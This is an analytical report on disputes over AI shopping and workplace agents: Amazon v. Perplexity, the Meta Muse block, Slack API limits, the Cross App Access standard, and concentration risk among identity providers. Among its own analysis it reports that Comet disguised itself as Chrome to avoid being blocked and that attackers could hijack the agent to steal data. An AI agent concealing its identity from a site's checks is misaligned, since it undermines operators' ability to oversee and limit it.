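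In the letter, Amazon cites reports that attackers could hijack Comet to steal data, and says that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for protecting them. Amazon also objects to how Comet shops, saying that it might not choose the best price and didn't offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way. According to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, Amazon further argued that it has to filter out AI-generated ad views before charging advertisers.

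Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermines its advertising and upselling (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). On appeal, it added that Amazon was trying to promote its own AI tools (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026). Perplexity argued that a shopper's assistant should be allowed to do what the shopper may do.

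On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data they had collected. She relied on an earlier case in which a company kept using Facebook through its users' accounts after Facebook had told it to stop. The appeals court suspended her order eight days later.

On 4 August a panel of the same court, the Ninth Circuit, threw the order out. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, applies to someone who "accesses" a computer without authorization. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Perplexity's servers exchanged data with the shopper's computer and never directly with Amazon's. So the shopper accessed Amazon, using Comet as a tool. In the Facebook case, by contrast, the defendant's own systems had caused messages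 to go out on Facebook directly. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the panel also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges.

The panel found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and its security concerns unconvincing. It wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). But the panel was weighing the evidence for a temporary order, so the ruling doesn't establish that Comet is safe.

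Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are entitled to guard against rogue agents and are best placed to do so, according to MLex (2026). The court refused on 10 September, and Comet could keep shopping while the case returned to the lower court. Amazon filed an amended complaint there on 21 September, which relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The accusation could matter because the ruling depended heavily on how Comet works.

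Contract law may serve Amazon better. The panel said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) cites the case of hiQ, which collected data from LinkedIn profiles. hiQ won its appeal under the hacking law, but a lower court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

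### Amazon's block on Meta's Muse

Amazon's defeat also didn't give agents a right to access its store. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, a new agent from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon said that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Constantin reported that Meta had said at launch that Muse can use passwords in secure storage without seeing them. Both companies' claims could be true, because an agent that never sees a password can still run on a system that stores it.

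Unlike Comet, Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), so Meta's computers probably contact Amazon directly. This difference may matter in court. Cooley warns that agents built this way run a greater risk under the hacking law. The ruling therefore gives developers a reason to put their agents in the shopper's own logged-in browser, where an agent may be able to do anything the shopper's login allows, which least privilege should prevent.

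### Slack, SAP and WhatsApp

Owners of business software can restrict outside agents more easily than shops can, because the agents usually get their data through an interface the owner controls. Slack, the workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, changed its terms on 29 May 2025 to ban bulk exports through this interface and the use of the data to train large language models. It also limited new installations of commercial apps that it hadn't approved for its marketplace to one request a minute for a channel's history, with at most 15 messages per request.

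Suppose the example firm also uses Slack and has ten million old messages:

```
unapproved app:       15 messages a minute      →  463 days
firm's own app:       50,000 messages a minute  →  3 hours 20 minutes
```

The second line uses the limits for apps that a customer builds for itself, which are 50 requests a minute and up to 1,000 messages per request. At that rate, the firm's engineers could copy the archive in an afternoon if the terms allowed it. An unapproved supplier would need more than a year.

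The change hurt Glean, which sells AI search across a company's documents and messages and builds an index of them in advance. Glean told customers that the change would make it harder for them to use their own data with the AI product of their choice. Slack, whose owner Salesforce sells its own AI search and agents, said it was protecting customers' data. It offered outside companies another interface that searches messages on request but doesn't let them keep copies. This interface is enough for an agent that needs to find one conversation, but it is less useful for a product that ranks Slack results alongside those from ten other programs.

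A similar dispute had already reached court in March 2025, when Celonis, whose software analyzes how companies carry out tasks such as paying invoices, sued the business software company SAP. Celonis alleged that SAP was using fees and restrictions to make it expensive for customers to share their SAP data with Celonis, while promoting SAP's own competing product. SAP disputes the claims. If Celonis is right, this is a direct example of raising a rival's costs, since SAP could win customers without improving its product or lowering its price.

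Meta, which refused to take Amazon out of Muse, has kept other companies' assistants out of WhatsApp. In October 2025 it changed the terms of WhatsApp's business service to exclude general-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, starting on 15 January 2026. Meta said these assistants strained systems built for companies to talk to their customers. Its own assistant stayed in WhatsApp. In December Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it investigated.

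### Large clouds or owners of customers and data

In these cases, the companies could refuse agents because they had the customers or the data. Slack and WhatsApp don't rent out computing, and SAP is far better known for its business software than for its cloud. Amazon owns the largest cloud business, but it could block Muse because it runs the store. AWS, by contrast, offers a browser service for agents that can sign requests with Web Bot Auth so that websites are less likely to block them.

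A large cloud provider has the same kind of power if it also owns a service that agents need to reach. Microsoft controls which agents, including its own Copilot, can reach a customer's mail and documents, and Google does the same for Gmail. Okta can vouch for an agent but can't make Slack or Amazon accept it. The mechanism therefore favors some of the large cloud companies because of their other businesses, and it may do little for identity providers that own no popular service.

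Companies that control access to customers can also trade that access with one another. In February 2026 Amazon announced a partnership with OpenAI that included a $50 billion investment, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Forrester thought the two might dominate shopping by agent. But in September TechSpot still listed OpenAI's agents among those Amazon was working to block, so the partnership had not yet given them access to Amazon's store. A small operator would have less to offer in such a negotiation than OpenAI.

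Service owners have less power when their customers can go elsewhere. A shop that sells the same printer paper as fifty others loses a sale when it refuses an agent, so it can't stay strict for long. By contrast, Amazon can expect many shoppers to come back without the agent, and a firm with ten years of messages in Slack can't easily switch to another service.

### Telling a security reason from a pretext

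A website owner can have a real security problem and still benefit from solving it in a way that hurts competitors. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman wrote that website owners need the power to fend off attacks but will claim more power than they need. Motives are hard to prove, so it is more useful to ask whether the restriction fits the danger.

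Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves makes sense for safety, because if thieves hijack an agent, the store has to know which orders came from it. Perplexity's refusal weakens its case, because disguising Comet as Chrome protected Comet from being blocked but did nothing to protect shoppers. Its fear of being blocked was reasonable, since Amazon had already blocked OpenAI's web crawler (Modern Retail, 2025), which identifies itself openly. A crawler doesn't buy anything, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that agents that identify themselves may still be blocked.

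A complete ban is harder to justify on security grounds. Amazon could let identified agents search and fill a basket, then require the shopper to approve any payment or new delivery address. If its concern is that agents store passwords, it could issue them access tokens limited to shopping instead. A hijacked agent could still put the wrong product in the basket. But if an agent's operator accepted all these measures and Amazon still refused access, security would no longer explain much of the refusal.

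The complaint that Comet may miss the best price is about the quality of its results, not security. Shoppers can judge that for themselves and stop using Comet if they are dissatisfied. Amazon also has a financial reason to want people looking at its pages. It earned $68 billion from advertising last year, according to TechSpot. If agents that ignore ads did 5% of the shopping that produces this income, Amazon could lose about $3.4 billion a year. Practical Ecommerce reported that eBay is also restricting independent agents on security grounds, and argued that the fight is really about control. That is plausible, but the security problem exists regardless of any financial motive.

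Amazon says that agents should respect a business's decision about whether to take part. Its own Buy for Me service uses an agent to buy from other companies' websites. In January 2026, independent retailers complained that their products had appeared in the service without their agreement, and Amazon said that businesses could ask it to remove them. So Amazon accepted refusals, but retailers had to opt out. Meta also didn't need permission to include Amazon in Muse, but unlike Amazon, it declined the request to stop.

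Slack's restrictions are harder to judge. An outside copy of the firm's messages could leak, or stay readable after Maria had lost access to a private channel, so a ban on bulk copying addresses a real danger. Giving outsiders a search interface is also less restrictive than shutting them out. But the firm may trust Glean with its messages and want it to have a copy. If Glean passed a strict audit and deleted messages whenever Slack did, the decision to accept the remaining risk should be mostly the firm's. Slack's case would be stronger if Salesforce's own AI products had to use the same search interface, with the same limits on keeping copies.

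## Open standards and independent identity companies

A common standard can let a firm choose its agents, applications and identity provider separately, though it can't make Slack or Amazon accept an agent. This freedom to choose is probably the best reason to doubt that safe deployment favors the large companies. In 2026 Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, adopted a standard that Okta had promoted, and it supported Okta's logins first, not Microsoft's. AWS and Google Cloud then joined an alliance that Okta had organized.

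### How a standard lets customers mix suppliers

Suppose the example firm uses 5 agent products and 40 business applications, and every agent has to work with every application:

```
separate connections:  5 × 40 = 200
shared standard:       5 + 40 =  45
```

With a standard, each product has to support only that standard, so nobody has to build 200 separate connections. A startup with a new agent then builds one connection instead of 40, and the firm can replace an agent without changing its applications.

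Companies rarely want this openness everywhere because demand for a product rises when the things people use with it get cheaper, as the programmer Joel Spolsky explained in his 2002 essay *Strategy Letter V*. Suppose a firm would pay at most $30 per user a month for an agent and its access controls together. If only one agent works with the controls and it costs $22, the firm has $8 left for the controls. If many agents work with them and competition brings the agent's price down to $10, the seller of the controls can charge up to $20.

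A company that supplies either agents or controls therefore gains from open standards for the other. Okta has no leading agent or office suite, so it promotes a standard for connecting other companies' products. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which gives Claude access to other companies' tools. Google, the smallest of the three large clouds, created Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents from different suppliers pass work to one another. If this reasoning is right, each company will be least open about the product that earns it the most money.

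### Who governs the standards

Most of these standards now belong to nonprofit bodies, though companies pay for much of the work:

| Standard or project | Governing body | Part played by the large clouds |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Agentic AI Foundation, within the Linux Foundation | AWS, Google and Microsoft were three of its eight top-level founding members |
| A2A | Linux Foundation | Google created it, and all three were among the seven founding companies |
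| SPIFFE | Cloud Native Computing Foundation, also within the Linux Foundation | All three pay for top-level membership |
| OAuth and its extensions | Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Their employees write some of the documents |
| OpenID Connect and guidance on agents | OpenID Foundation | Google and Microsoft have been corporate members, as has Okta |
| Guidance on agent identity | NIST | They can comment and offer products for testing |

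Companies that fund a foundation don't necessarily control its standards. At the Linux Foundation, a project's maintainers usually make the technical decisions, and members' fees pay for staff, events and marketing. The IETF has no membership fee, and people take part as individuals. But the work takes months of meetings and drafting, and Microsoft or Okta can more easily pay someone to do it than a startup with ten employees can.

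There is no reliable count of how much standards work the large clouds do, and their share seems to vary widely. RFC 8693, the token-exchange standard, has five authors, two of whom worked at Microsoft. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell 2026), a newer draft that Okta champions, has three authors, none of whom works for a large cloud. It lists one at Okta, one at Ping Identity, and McGuinness as independent. SPIFFE owes much to Scytale, a startup that Hewlett Packard Enterprise bought in 2020. WorkOS, which sells login software to other software companies, paid for some of the time that South spent on the OpenID Foundation's paper about agents. Small companies can clearly influence standards, and they have products to sell, as the large ones do.

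NIST, which has no product to sell, began an initiative on agent standards at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation in February 2026, alongside the concept paper by Booth and colleagues from its cybersecurity center. Otsuka and colleagues called the paper's direction sound but found no guidance in it that a firm could implement. The planned demonstration project could be more useful. In an earlier project on checking every request inside a company's network, NIST worked with 24 suppliers, including AWS, Google, Microsoft, Okta and Ping, and published 19 working examples. A tested combination of products from different companies would help a cautious buyer more than another specification, and it might most help suppliers the buyer hasn't heard of.

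### How Cross App Access works

Okta's favored standard, Cross App Access, concerns the link between two applications. Suppose Maria wants Claude to read her tasks in Asana, a work-planning program. With ordinary OAuth, she approves the link herself on a consent screen. She logs in to both applications through her employer's identity provider, but Parecki and colleagues point out that the provider can't see such a link. If all 2,000 employees connect Claude to five applications each, they create 10,000 links that no administrator approved.

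Cross App Access gives that decision to the employer. Suppose the example firm used Okta as its identity provider. Maria logs in to Claude through Okta, and Claude asks Okta for permission to contact Asana. Okta checks the firm's policy, which might allow this link for the sales team only. If the policy allows it, Okta signs a short-lived token called an ID-JAG, which in simplified form might be:

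```
issued by:    example firm's Okta
user:         maria
application:  Claude
for:          Asana's authorization server
may request:  read tasks
expires:      10:05
```

To read any tasks, Claude must first send this token to Asana's authorization server, which checks Okta's signature, applies Asana's own rules and issues an ordinary access token. Asana can grant less access than Okta approved, or refuse altogether. Slack could therefore support Cross App Access and still limit how many messages an outside agent may copy.

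The arrangement makes agents safer in some ways. Administrators can see the links in one place, and Maria can't connect her private account by mistake. But she no longer has to approve the link, so she may not know that Claude can read her tasks.

In June 2026 the Model Context Protocol project declared its version of Cross App Access stable. The first applications to accept it included Asana, Atlassian, Canva and Figma. Claude and Microsoft's programming tool Visual Studio Code could use it to request access. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* explains that customers can also use the standard with connectors they build themselves. The standard therefore widens the choice of agents and applications.

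The protocol also shifts decisions about access to tools from the employee and the application to the identity provider, which the MCP project describes as the "authoritative decision-maker". The provider now holds the rules for these connections and a record of which ones it approved. Okta told software platforms that if they adopted the protocol, their customers could "plug directly into Okta's identity and policy engine".

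This needn't make Okta much harder to leave. If all 45 products in the earlier example support the standard, engineers would have to connect each one to the new identity provider. At two hours per product and $100 an hour, that would cost $9,000, plus the cost of copying the rules about which teams may use which link. By comparison, moving the example firm's 3,000 access rules would cost $600,000.

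The low figure depends on another provider working with the same products. Claude's version became generally available on 24 August with Okta as the only supported identity provider, according to WorkOS's *Three identity vendors shipped the same agent access pattern in eight days* (2026). At that point, a firm that left Okta would have lost the feature in Claude, however open the specification was.

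WorkOS argues that the standard will outgrow Okta, because Okta, Auth0 and Descope all released versions of it between 24 August and 1 September. Okta owns Auth0, so of the other two only Descope is a separate company. Its product accepts tokens from Okta, Ping and other providers that follow the standard. In a post for the Agentic AI Foundation, employees of Solo.io and Okta showed how an open-source gateway can use the ID-JAG token. WorkOS also sells software that accepts these tokens, so it benefits if readers believe the standard is neutral.

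### Okta's agent products

Okta (2026) offers its agent controls in two parts. Agent SSO, which uses Cross App Access, is included at no extra charge in the single sign-on product that more than 20,000 customers already have. Okta for AI Agents, a separate subscription, finds unregistered agents, assigns each one a human owner, covers agents that don't support Cross App Access, and can shut an agent down.

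Okta is therefore bundling too. Although it is much smaller than Microsoft, it has an incumbent's advantage over a startup that sells only Cross App Access connections, because the startup must compete with a free alternative at more than 20,000 companies. An independent supplier faces much the same problem at a firm that already has Microsoft's E7 package.

Okta is more flexible about where customers keep their employees' accounts, the area where Microsoft is strongest. In May, Okta (2026) announced that Okta for AI Agents could work alongside Entra ID, Ping and other identity providers. The standard support it added in November for providers that use Cross App Access also covers Agent SSO, according to クラウド Watch. The example firm could therefore leave its 2,000 accounts in Entra ID and still buy Okta's paid agent controls. This fits Spolsky's argument, because Okta can give up the accounts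 if it earns enough from the controls.

Okta also connected its product to Amazon's AgentCore in May. Administrators can use Okta to import agents built there, assign them owners and revoke their access. AWS allows this even though it includes its own identity service in AgentCore. It may care more about renting out the computing that the agents use.

### The Blueprint Alliance

In September Okta announced the Blueprint Alliance with 11 other companies. Campus Technology's *Industry Alliance Targets Common Security Model for AI Agents* (2026) lists AWS, Google Cloud, Salesforce, ServiceNow and CrowdStrike among them. The alliance published a shared design for finding agents, limiting their access, monitoring them and responding when something goes wrong. The design builds on an earlier Okta framework, and the members plan to test their products together.

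Microsoft isn't a founding member. It may not have been invited, or it may have seen little benefit in helping customers combine products that compete with Entra ID. AWS and Google have more to gain because neither has a workplace identity business as strong as Entra ID, and a firm that manages its identities with Okta may find it easier to run agents outside Microsoft's cloud.

According to Gayton (2026), in *Okta advances agentic AI security through Blueprint Alliance*, Okta's deputy security chief, Charlotte Wylie, said in a broadcast interview that the industry had to work together to solve the problem as fast as customers need. But the alliance requires little of its members so far. Thiemann, in *Oktane '26 brings clarity to AI agent identity security*, noted that it doesn't prescribe any technologies, because the members' competing interests would have made agreement impossible. A shared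 diagram can help the example firm notice that nobody is monitoring its expense agent, but it doesn't oblige AWS to accept another company's access rules. The joint tests will be better evidence, especially if the members publish the combinations that fail.

### Revenue, startups and AI labs

Okta's revenue is growing by about 12% a year, but its backlog, the value of signed contracts it hasn't yet fulfilled, rose 17% to $5.02 billion by the end of October, according to 金融界's *Okta(OKTA.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Backlog can grow because customers buy more or sign longer contracts. In the July quarter, Okta (2026) reported the same 17% rise in total backlog but a 14% rise in the part due within a year, so longer contracts probably explain some of the gap between backlog and revenue growth.

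New products made up more than 30% of the value of Okta's new contracts in the latest quarter, and its number of AI customers doubled. But the new products include more than agent controls, and a small number of customers can easily double. In August, 新浪网's *Okta(OKTA.US)Q2电话会* (2026) reported that agent security had yet to take off and should become a new source of growth in 2028. These figures show that Okta is healthy and has interested customers, but not yet that it is winning the market for agent controls.

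There are many startups, but most don't disclose their revenue. Keycard, Scalekit and WorkOS all support Cross App Access, and Otsuka and colleagues describe several other companies that sell tools for a single task, such as finding forgotten agents or checking the credentials of visiting ones. These products use incompatible credentials and different rules for delegation. A firm that buys the best product for each task may therefore have to connect them itself, which makes a package from one supplier more attractive.

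The AI labs could help or hurt the independents. Anthropic gave Okta a head start by supporting it first. But a lab can also sell its own controls. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform where companies build agents and give them identities and permissions. Frontier's controls might be enough for a firm that uses only OpenAI's agents, but a firm that also uses Claude and Microsoft's Copilot has more reason to want controls from a company that makes none of these products.

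### Who buys the identity specialists

Independent suppliers can also disappear through acquisition. Palo Alto Networks' $25 billion purchase of CyberArk is the largest example. In 2025 IBM completed its purchase of HashiCorp, whose software stores secret keys and can now use SPIFFE identities. Later that year Twilio bought the login startup Stytch, and ServiceNow agreed to buy Veza, which tracks who has access to what. In January 2026 CrowdStrike agreed to buy SGNL, which decides on access as each request arrives. The private equity firm Thoma Bravo had already bought Ping and its competitor ForgeRock and combined them.

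None of these buyers is AWS, Microsoft or Google. The takeovers therefore suggest that identity is moving into larger bundles, but not that the three large clouds will own it. Customers may even gain if Palo Alto Networks can offer a bundle strong enough to compete with Microsoft's, though the remaining specialists would then have to compete with more than one bundle.

The prospect of an acquisition also encourages people to start identity companies, since investors can make money even if the startup never becomes as large as Okta. These startups keep introducing new ideas. But if larger companies buy every successful one and bundle its product with their own, customers may always have new independent suppliers but few established ones.

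### Where the standards stop helping

A product can follow a standard without working with every other product that does. Atlassian's documentation for Cross App Access covered only Okta, and customers with Microsoft Entra ID couldn't confirm that it would work for them. Atlassian's request page *Add Microsoft Entra ID Supportability for Enterprise Managed Authentication (XAA)* says the method isn't specific to Okta, but Atlassian hadn't tested it with Entra ID. The request had two votes when the page was saved in August 2026, so it is weak evidence of demand for Entra ID support.

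Support in programmers' tools is also incomplete. Okta said in late 2025 that MCP's official software kits would support Cross App Access in TypeScript and Java. WorkOS reports that the TypeScript kit now has this support, but the maintainers rejected the Java version. A company whose tools are written in Java has to add the support itself.

Suppliers also choose which parts of a standard to support. Microsoft's agent identity platform uses OAuth, MCP and A2A, according to a release note reposted in Devicebase's *General Availability* (2026). But its blueprints, the templates from which Entra ID creates agents, are Microsoft's own, and a firm that moves to Okta has to recreate whatever it controlled through them. Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026) notes that Entra ID also doesn't implement an OAuth standard for registering new applications automatically, so an administrator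 has to register each one. This is a weak criticism of Microsoft, because the standard was optional in MCP, which has since replaced it with one that WorkOS considers more portable.

The largest gap is in permissions. In Okta's comparison of its two products, the entry for what agents can do is "N/A" for Agent SSO, the product built on the open standard. Only the paid product includes reviews of an agent's access, detailed authorization and a shutdown switch. Cross App Access also starts from a logged-in user, so it doesn't fit an agent that processes invoices overnight without acting for a particular person.

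The other standards leave the same gap. Otsuka and colleagues found that MCP deliberately leaves identity out of scope, and that A2A lets an agent check another agent's signed description but leaves access decisions to other systems. For the example firm, open standards could make 45 connections easy to move but still leave all 3,000 of its access rules in place.

The case for independent identity companies is strong for a firm that uses dozens of applications from different sellers, but much weaker for one whose agents stay inside Microsoft 365 or AWS. Forkast likewise describes Entra ID as the main choice for firms committed to Microsoft, and Okta as aiming at those with many suppliers.

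### What market data would settle the question

Okta's sales figures alone can't show whether independent identity companies are holding their share. Suppose customers' total spending on agent controls rises from $100 million to $400 million a year, while spending on Okta's rises from $20 million to $50 million. Okta's sales would have grown by 150%, but its share would have fallen from 20% to 12.5%.

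Revenue shares would also be misleading, because a control that comes free with a package brings in no revenue of its own. Counting the agents covered by each supplier's controls would be better, as long as the count includes only controls that firms have switched on. The figures should also separate the supplier that confirms an agent's identity from the one that decides what it may do, because Okta could have half of the first market and almost none of the second.

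The most useful group to follow would be firms that already have Microsoft's E7 package. If 30% of them paid for another supplier's agent controls in 2026 and about 30% still did in 2028, the independents would be keeping their share of customers where competition is hardest. If the figure fell to 10%, researchers would have to ask the firms that dropped those controls whether they had come to prefer Microsoft's or just didn't want to pay twice.

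Any count of customers by type of vendor needs a rule, set in advance, for handling takeovers. Because of a takeover, CyberArk's customers counted as customers of a specialist in January 2026 and of a general security company in March, although most of them were probably using the same product.

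## What concentration does to security

Attackers will target the companies that supply agent controls, because an identity provider holds the means to enter all its customers' systems. The number of suppliers therefore affects both how often firms are breached and how many are breached at once.

A large provider has some advantages in defense. It can pay investigators to work through the night, and it can learn from an attack on one customer what to look for at the others. If a popular agent turns out to be unsafe, the provider can revoke its tokens for every customer at once. With ten small providers, some customers would have to wait until their own provider learned of the problem. But a mistake by the large provider, such as revoking an agent that works properly, also affects every customer.

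### One provider or ten for 100 firms

Suppose 100 firms all use one provider, which has a 1% chance each year of a breach that exposes every customer. Now suppose ten smaller providers each serve ten of those firms instead. Their defenses are weaker, so each has a 2% chance of such a breach, but a breach at one doesn't make a breach at another more likely.

| | One provider | Ten independent providers |
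|---|---:|---:|
| Average number of firms exposed per year | 1 | 2 |
| Chance that at least one firm is exposed | 1% | 18% |
| Chance that 50 or more are exposed | 1% | less than one in a million |
| Chance that all 100 are exposed | 1% | practically zero |

The single provider halves the average but creates a real chance that every firm is breached in the same year. With ten providers, breaches occur in almost one year in five but hardly ever affect more than 20 firms.

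Which arrangement is better depends on whether a breach costs a firm more when the other firms are breached too. If each exposed firm loses $1 million however many others are exposed, breaches cost the firms an average of $2 million a year with ten providers and $1 million with a single provider. The single provider is worse if a breach that exposes all 100 firms costs each of them more than $2 million. Losses could easily be that high if the firms include most of a country's banks, or if they all need the same few investigators in the same week.

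A firm choosing a provider has little reason to consider the risk that all 100 firms will be breached at once. It compares its own 1% chance of a breach at the large provider with 2% at a smaller one, and picks the large provider. The other 99 firms do the same. Each firm is now safer, but the chance that all of them are breached together has risen from practically zero to 1%.

These percentages are invented, and reliable breach rates by size of provider are hard to find. A provider with 100 customers is a more valuable target than one with ten, so attackers may put more effort into it. If that raises its yearly chance of a breach above 2%, it no longer has the lower average either.

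Ten providers may also be less independent than they look. Suppose all ten use the same open-source login software, which has a 1% chance each year of a flaw that exposes all their customers. The chance of a total breach is then about 1%, as with the single provider, while the average number of firms breached rises to about three a year. Such shared software is common. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026, AI helped researchers find flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many of the world's websites, and then in Java, which many large companies use. Firms with entirely different suppliers had to install the same urgent updates.

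A large provider can also divide its customers into separate groups. If it kept the 100 firms in ten groups, each with its own keys and a 1% annual chance of a breach, the average would stay at one firm a year, but a breach of all 100 would be almost impossible. This depends on the separation working, and Microsoft's failed in 2023.

### Breaches at Microsoft and Okta

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They had a key that Microsoft used to sign access tokens, and with it they forged tokens that Microsoft's mail service accepted. The US government's findings are in the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

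The key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but software kits that Microsoft and its partners used didn't properly separate consumer keys from business ones. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. Staff replaced such keys by hand, and Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether that year after the process contributed to a major cloud outage. It had no automatic warning about old keys. The outage may help explain why Microsoft left the old key in place, since even routine maintenance becomes risky when so many customers depend on a service.

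The hackers entered the mailboxes of 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They could have opened almost any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. The number of victims stayed small because the hackers wanted particular people's email.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the breach was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that other large clouds had protections Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, relied as much as possible on tokens that it recorded in a database when issuing them, which makes forgeries easier to detect. Oracle, whose cloud is much smaller than Microsoft's, required separate keys for each customer. A large company can afford better defenses, but it has to choose to pay for them. Because there were several clouds, the board could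 compare Microsoft's practices with those of competitors.

Microsoft's size did help once the investigation began. The company canceled the key on 24 June, eight days after the State Department reported the problem, and only Microsoft could identify most of the victims. But by March 2024 it still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key. Robert Joyce, a member of the board, credited Microsoft with significant work on its security (Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*).

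In 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID that could have let an attacker take over almost any customer's accounts. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241*, the official record, gives it the maximum severity score of 10. Mollema says in *One Token to rule them all* that he reported the flaw to Microsoft the day he found it and that Microsoft fixed it within days. Customers didn't have to do anything. If 100 firms had run the software themselves, each would have had to install an update, and some would surely have been late.

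According to ITPro's *A terrifying Microsoft flaw*, nobody appears to have exploited the flaw, but SecurityWeek noted that an attack could have left no trace. Practical 365 pointed out that the flaw went undetected throughout the Secure Future Initiative, the security program Microsoft started after the 2023 breach.

Okta, the best-known independent alternative, was itself breached in the autumn of 2023. An intruder got into its customer support system through a service account, an account used by a program. Okta's security chief wrote that an employee had saved the password in a personal Google account and that it probably leaked from there (Bradbury, 2023, *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*).

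The intruder opened files from 134 customers, less than 1% of Okta's customers, and took over active login sessions at five of them. Okta later found that the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses of nearly everyone who used the support system. The exceptions included customers in Okta's high-security government environments, which had a separate support system, according to SecurityWeek. That separation kept their details out of the download. When Okta closed the investigation, it announced that a forensics firm it had hired had found no evidence of further malicious activity.

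The password manager company 1Password had reported suspicious activity on 29 September, 18 days before Okta disabled the account on 17 October. Okta's investigators had been checking one type of log entry, but the intruder opened files in a way that produced another. They found the right entries only after another customer, the security company BeyondTrust, gave them an internet address to search for.

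In the two Microsoft cases, outsiders also noticed the problems first, the State Department in 2023 and Mollema in 2025. This weakens the claim that a provider with more data will necessarily spot an attack sooner. But the cases are a biased sample, because an attack that a provider stops within an hour rarely becomes news. They still suggest that a provider benefits from customers and researchers who can check its work.

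### The theft of Drift's access tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It connects to the systems where those companies keep sales records, so it holds access tokens for those systems. Its owner, Salesloft, is much smaller than Microsoft.

According to The Record, an attacker had access to Salesloft's account on the code-hosting service GitHub from March to June 2025. The attacker later stole customers' tokens from Drift's systems on AWS, The Record reported. Between 8 and 18 August, the attacker used these tokens to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organizations that might have been affected.

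A small supplier can also be a single point of failure. The Drift theft may have reached over 30 times as many organizations as the theft of Microsoft's key, although that key could have opened far more systems. Many small suppliers don't help a customer much if each holds tokens for hundreds of companies and protects them poorly.

Permissions limited some of the damage. Google's investigators reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) that the attacker also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The attacker could reach only the accounts that customers had connected to Drift, not the rest of a company's mail.

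The large platforms also helped to stop the theft. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce, and Google later revoked those for Drift's email connection. Customers didn't have to find each token themselves. But the attacker had also searched the stolen data for passwords and AWS keys, and revoking Drift's tokens didn't disable those.

Takeovers can bring in problems of this kind. Salesloft had bought Drift the year before. Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks in 2020 and later gave an Affirmed engineer access to its network from a laptop that the Chinese group had already compromised. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft suspects a link to the 2023 breach but has produced no specific evidence. The larger companies now buying identity specialists therefore need to check what they are connecting to their networks.

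### When a provider goes down

An outage can stop every agent that depends on the provider, though it exposes no secrets. On 20 October 2025, a fault at AWS's data centers in Virginia disrupted services such as Snapchat and Venmo, and AWS took about 15 hours to restore normal operation. Amazon said its automated software had left an empty address record for a database service, so other programs couldn't find the service. Some customers also couldn't log in to AWS, which made it hard to use its tools to work around the problem.

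Microsoft 365 failed on 12 November 2026. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, put the total duration at 23 hours and 50 minutes. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for just under nine hours a year, so this outage lasted as long as nearly three years of downtime at that rate.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden defect in a Windows configuration that Exchange Online used. The defect appeared when planned maintenance and extra traffic from Teams coincided with North America's busiest hours, although the system should have coped with all three. The outage also affected Copilot, Defender, Intune and Purview, a tool companies use to search audit logs. A firm could therefore have lost some of its agents and some of the tools that monitor them on the same day. Entra ID wasn't on Microsoft's list of affected services.

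Several other organizations had outages in the following days. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, listed nine outages, including Microsoft's, and found different causes where details were available. Air traffic in the US stopped after a network overload, possibly triggered by a new router. At the personnel software company Workday, a backup site wrote data into live databases. Only the National Security Agency's outage had an explicit link to security updates. According to Grantham-Philips and colleagues, the US government said it had no indication that the outages were connected or caused by attackers.

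Downdetector, which collects users' reports of problems, received 6.4 million reports from the US in one week. Its research chief called the cluster of outages "a bit of a coincidence" and saw a falling trend (Gioino, 2026, *‘The whole internet screams at once’*). These outages show how many people depend on a few companies, but they are poor evidence that concentration makes outages more frequent.

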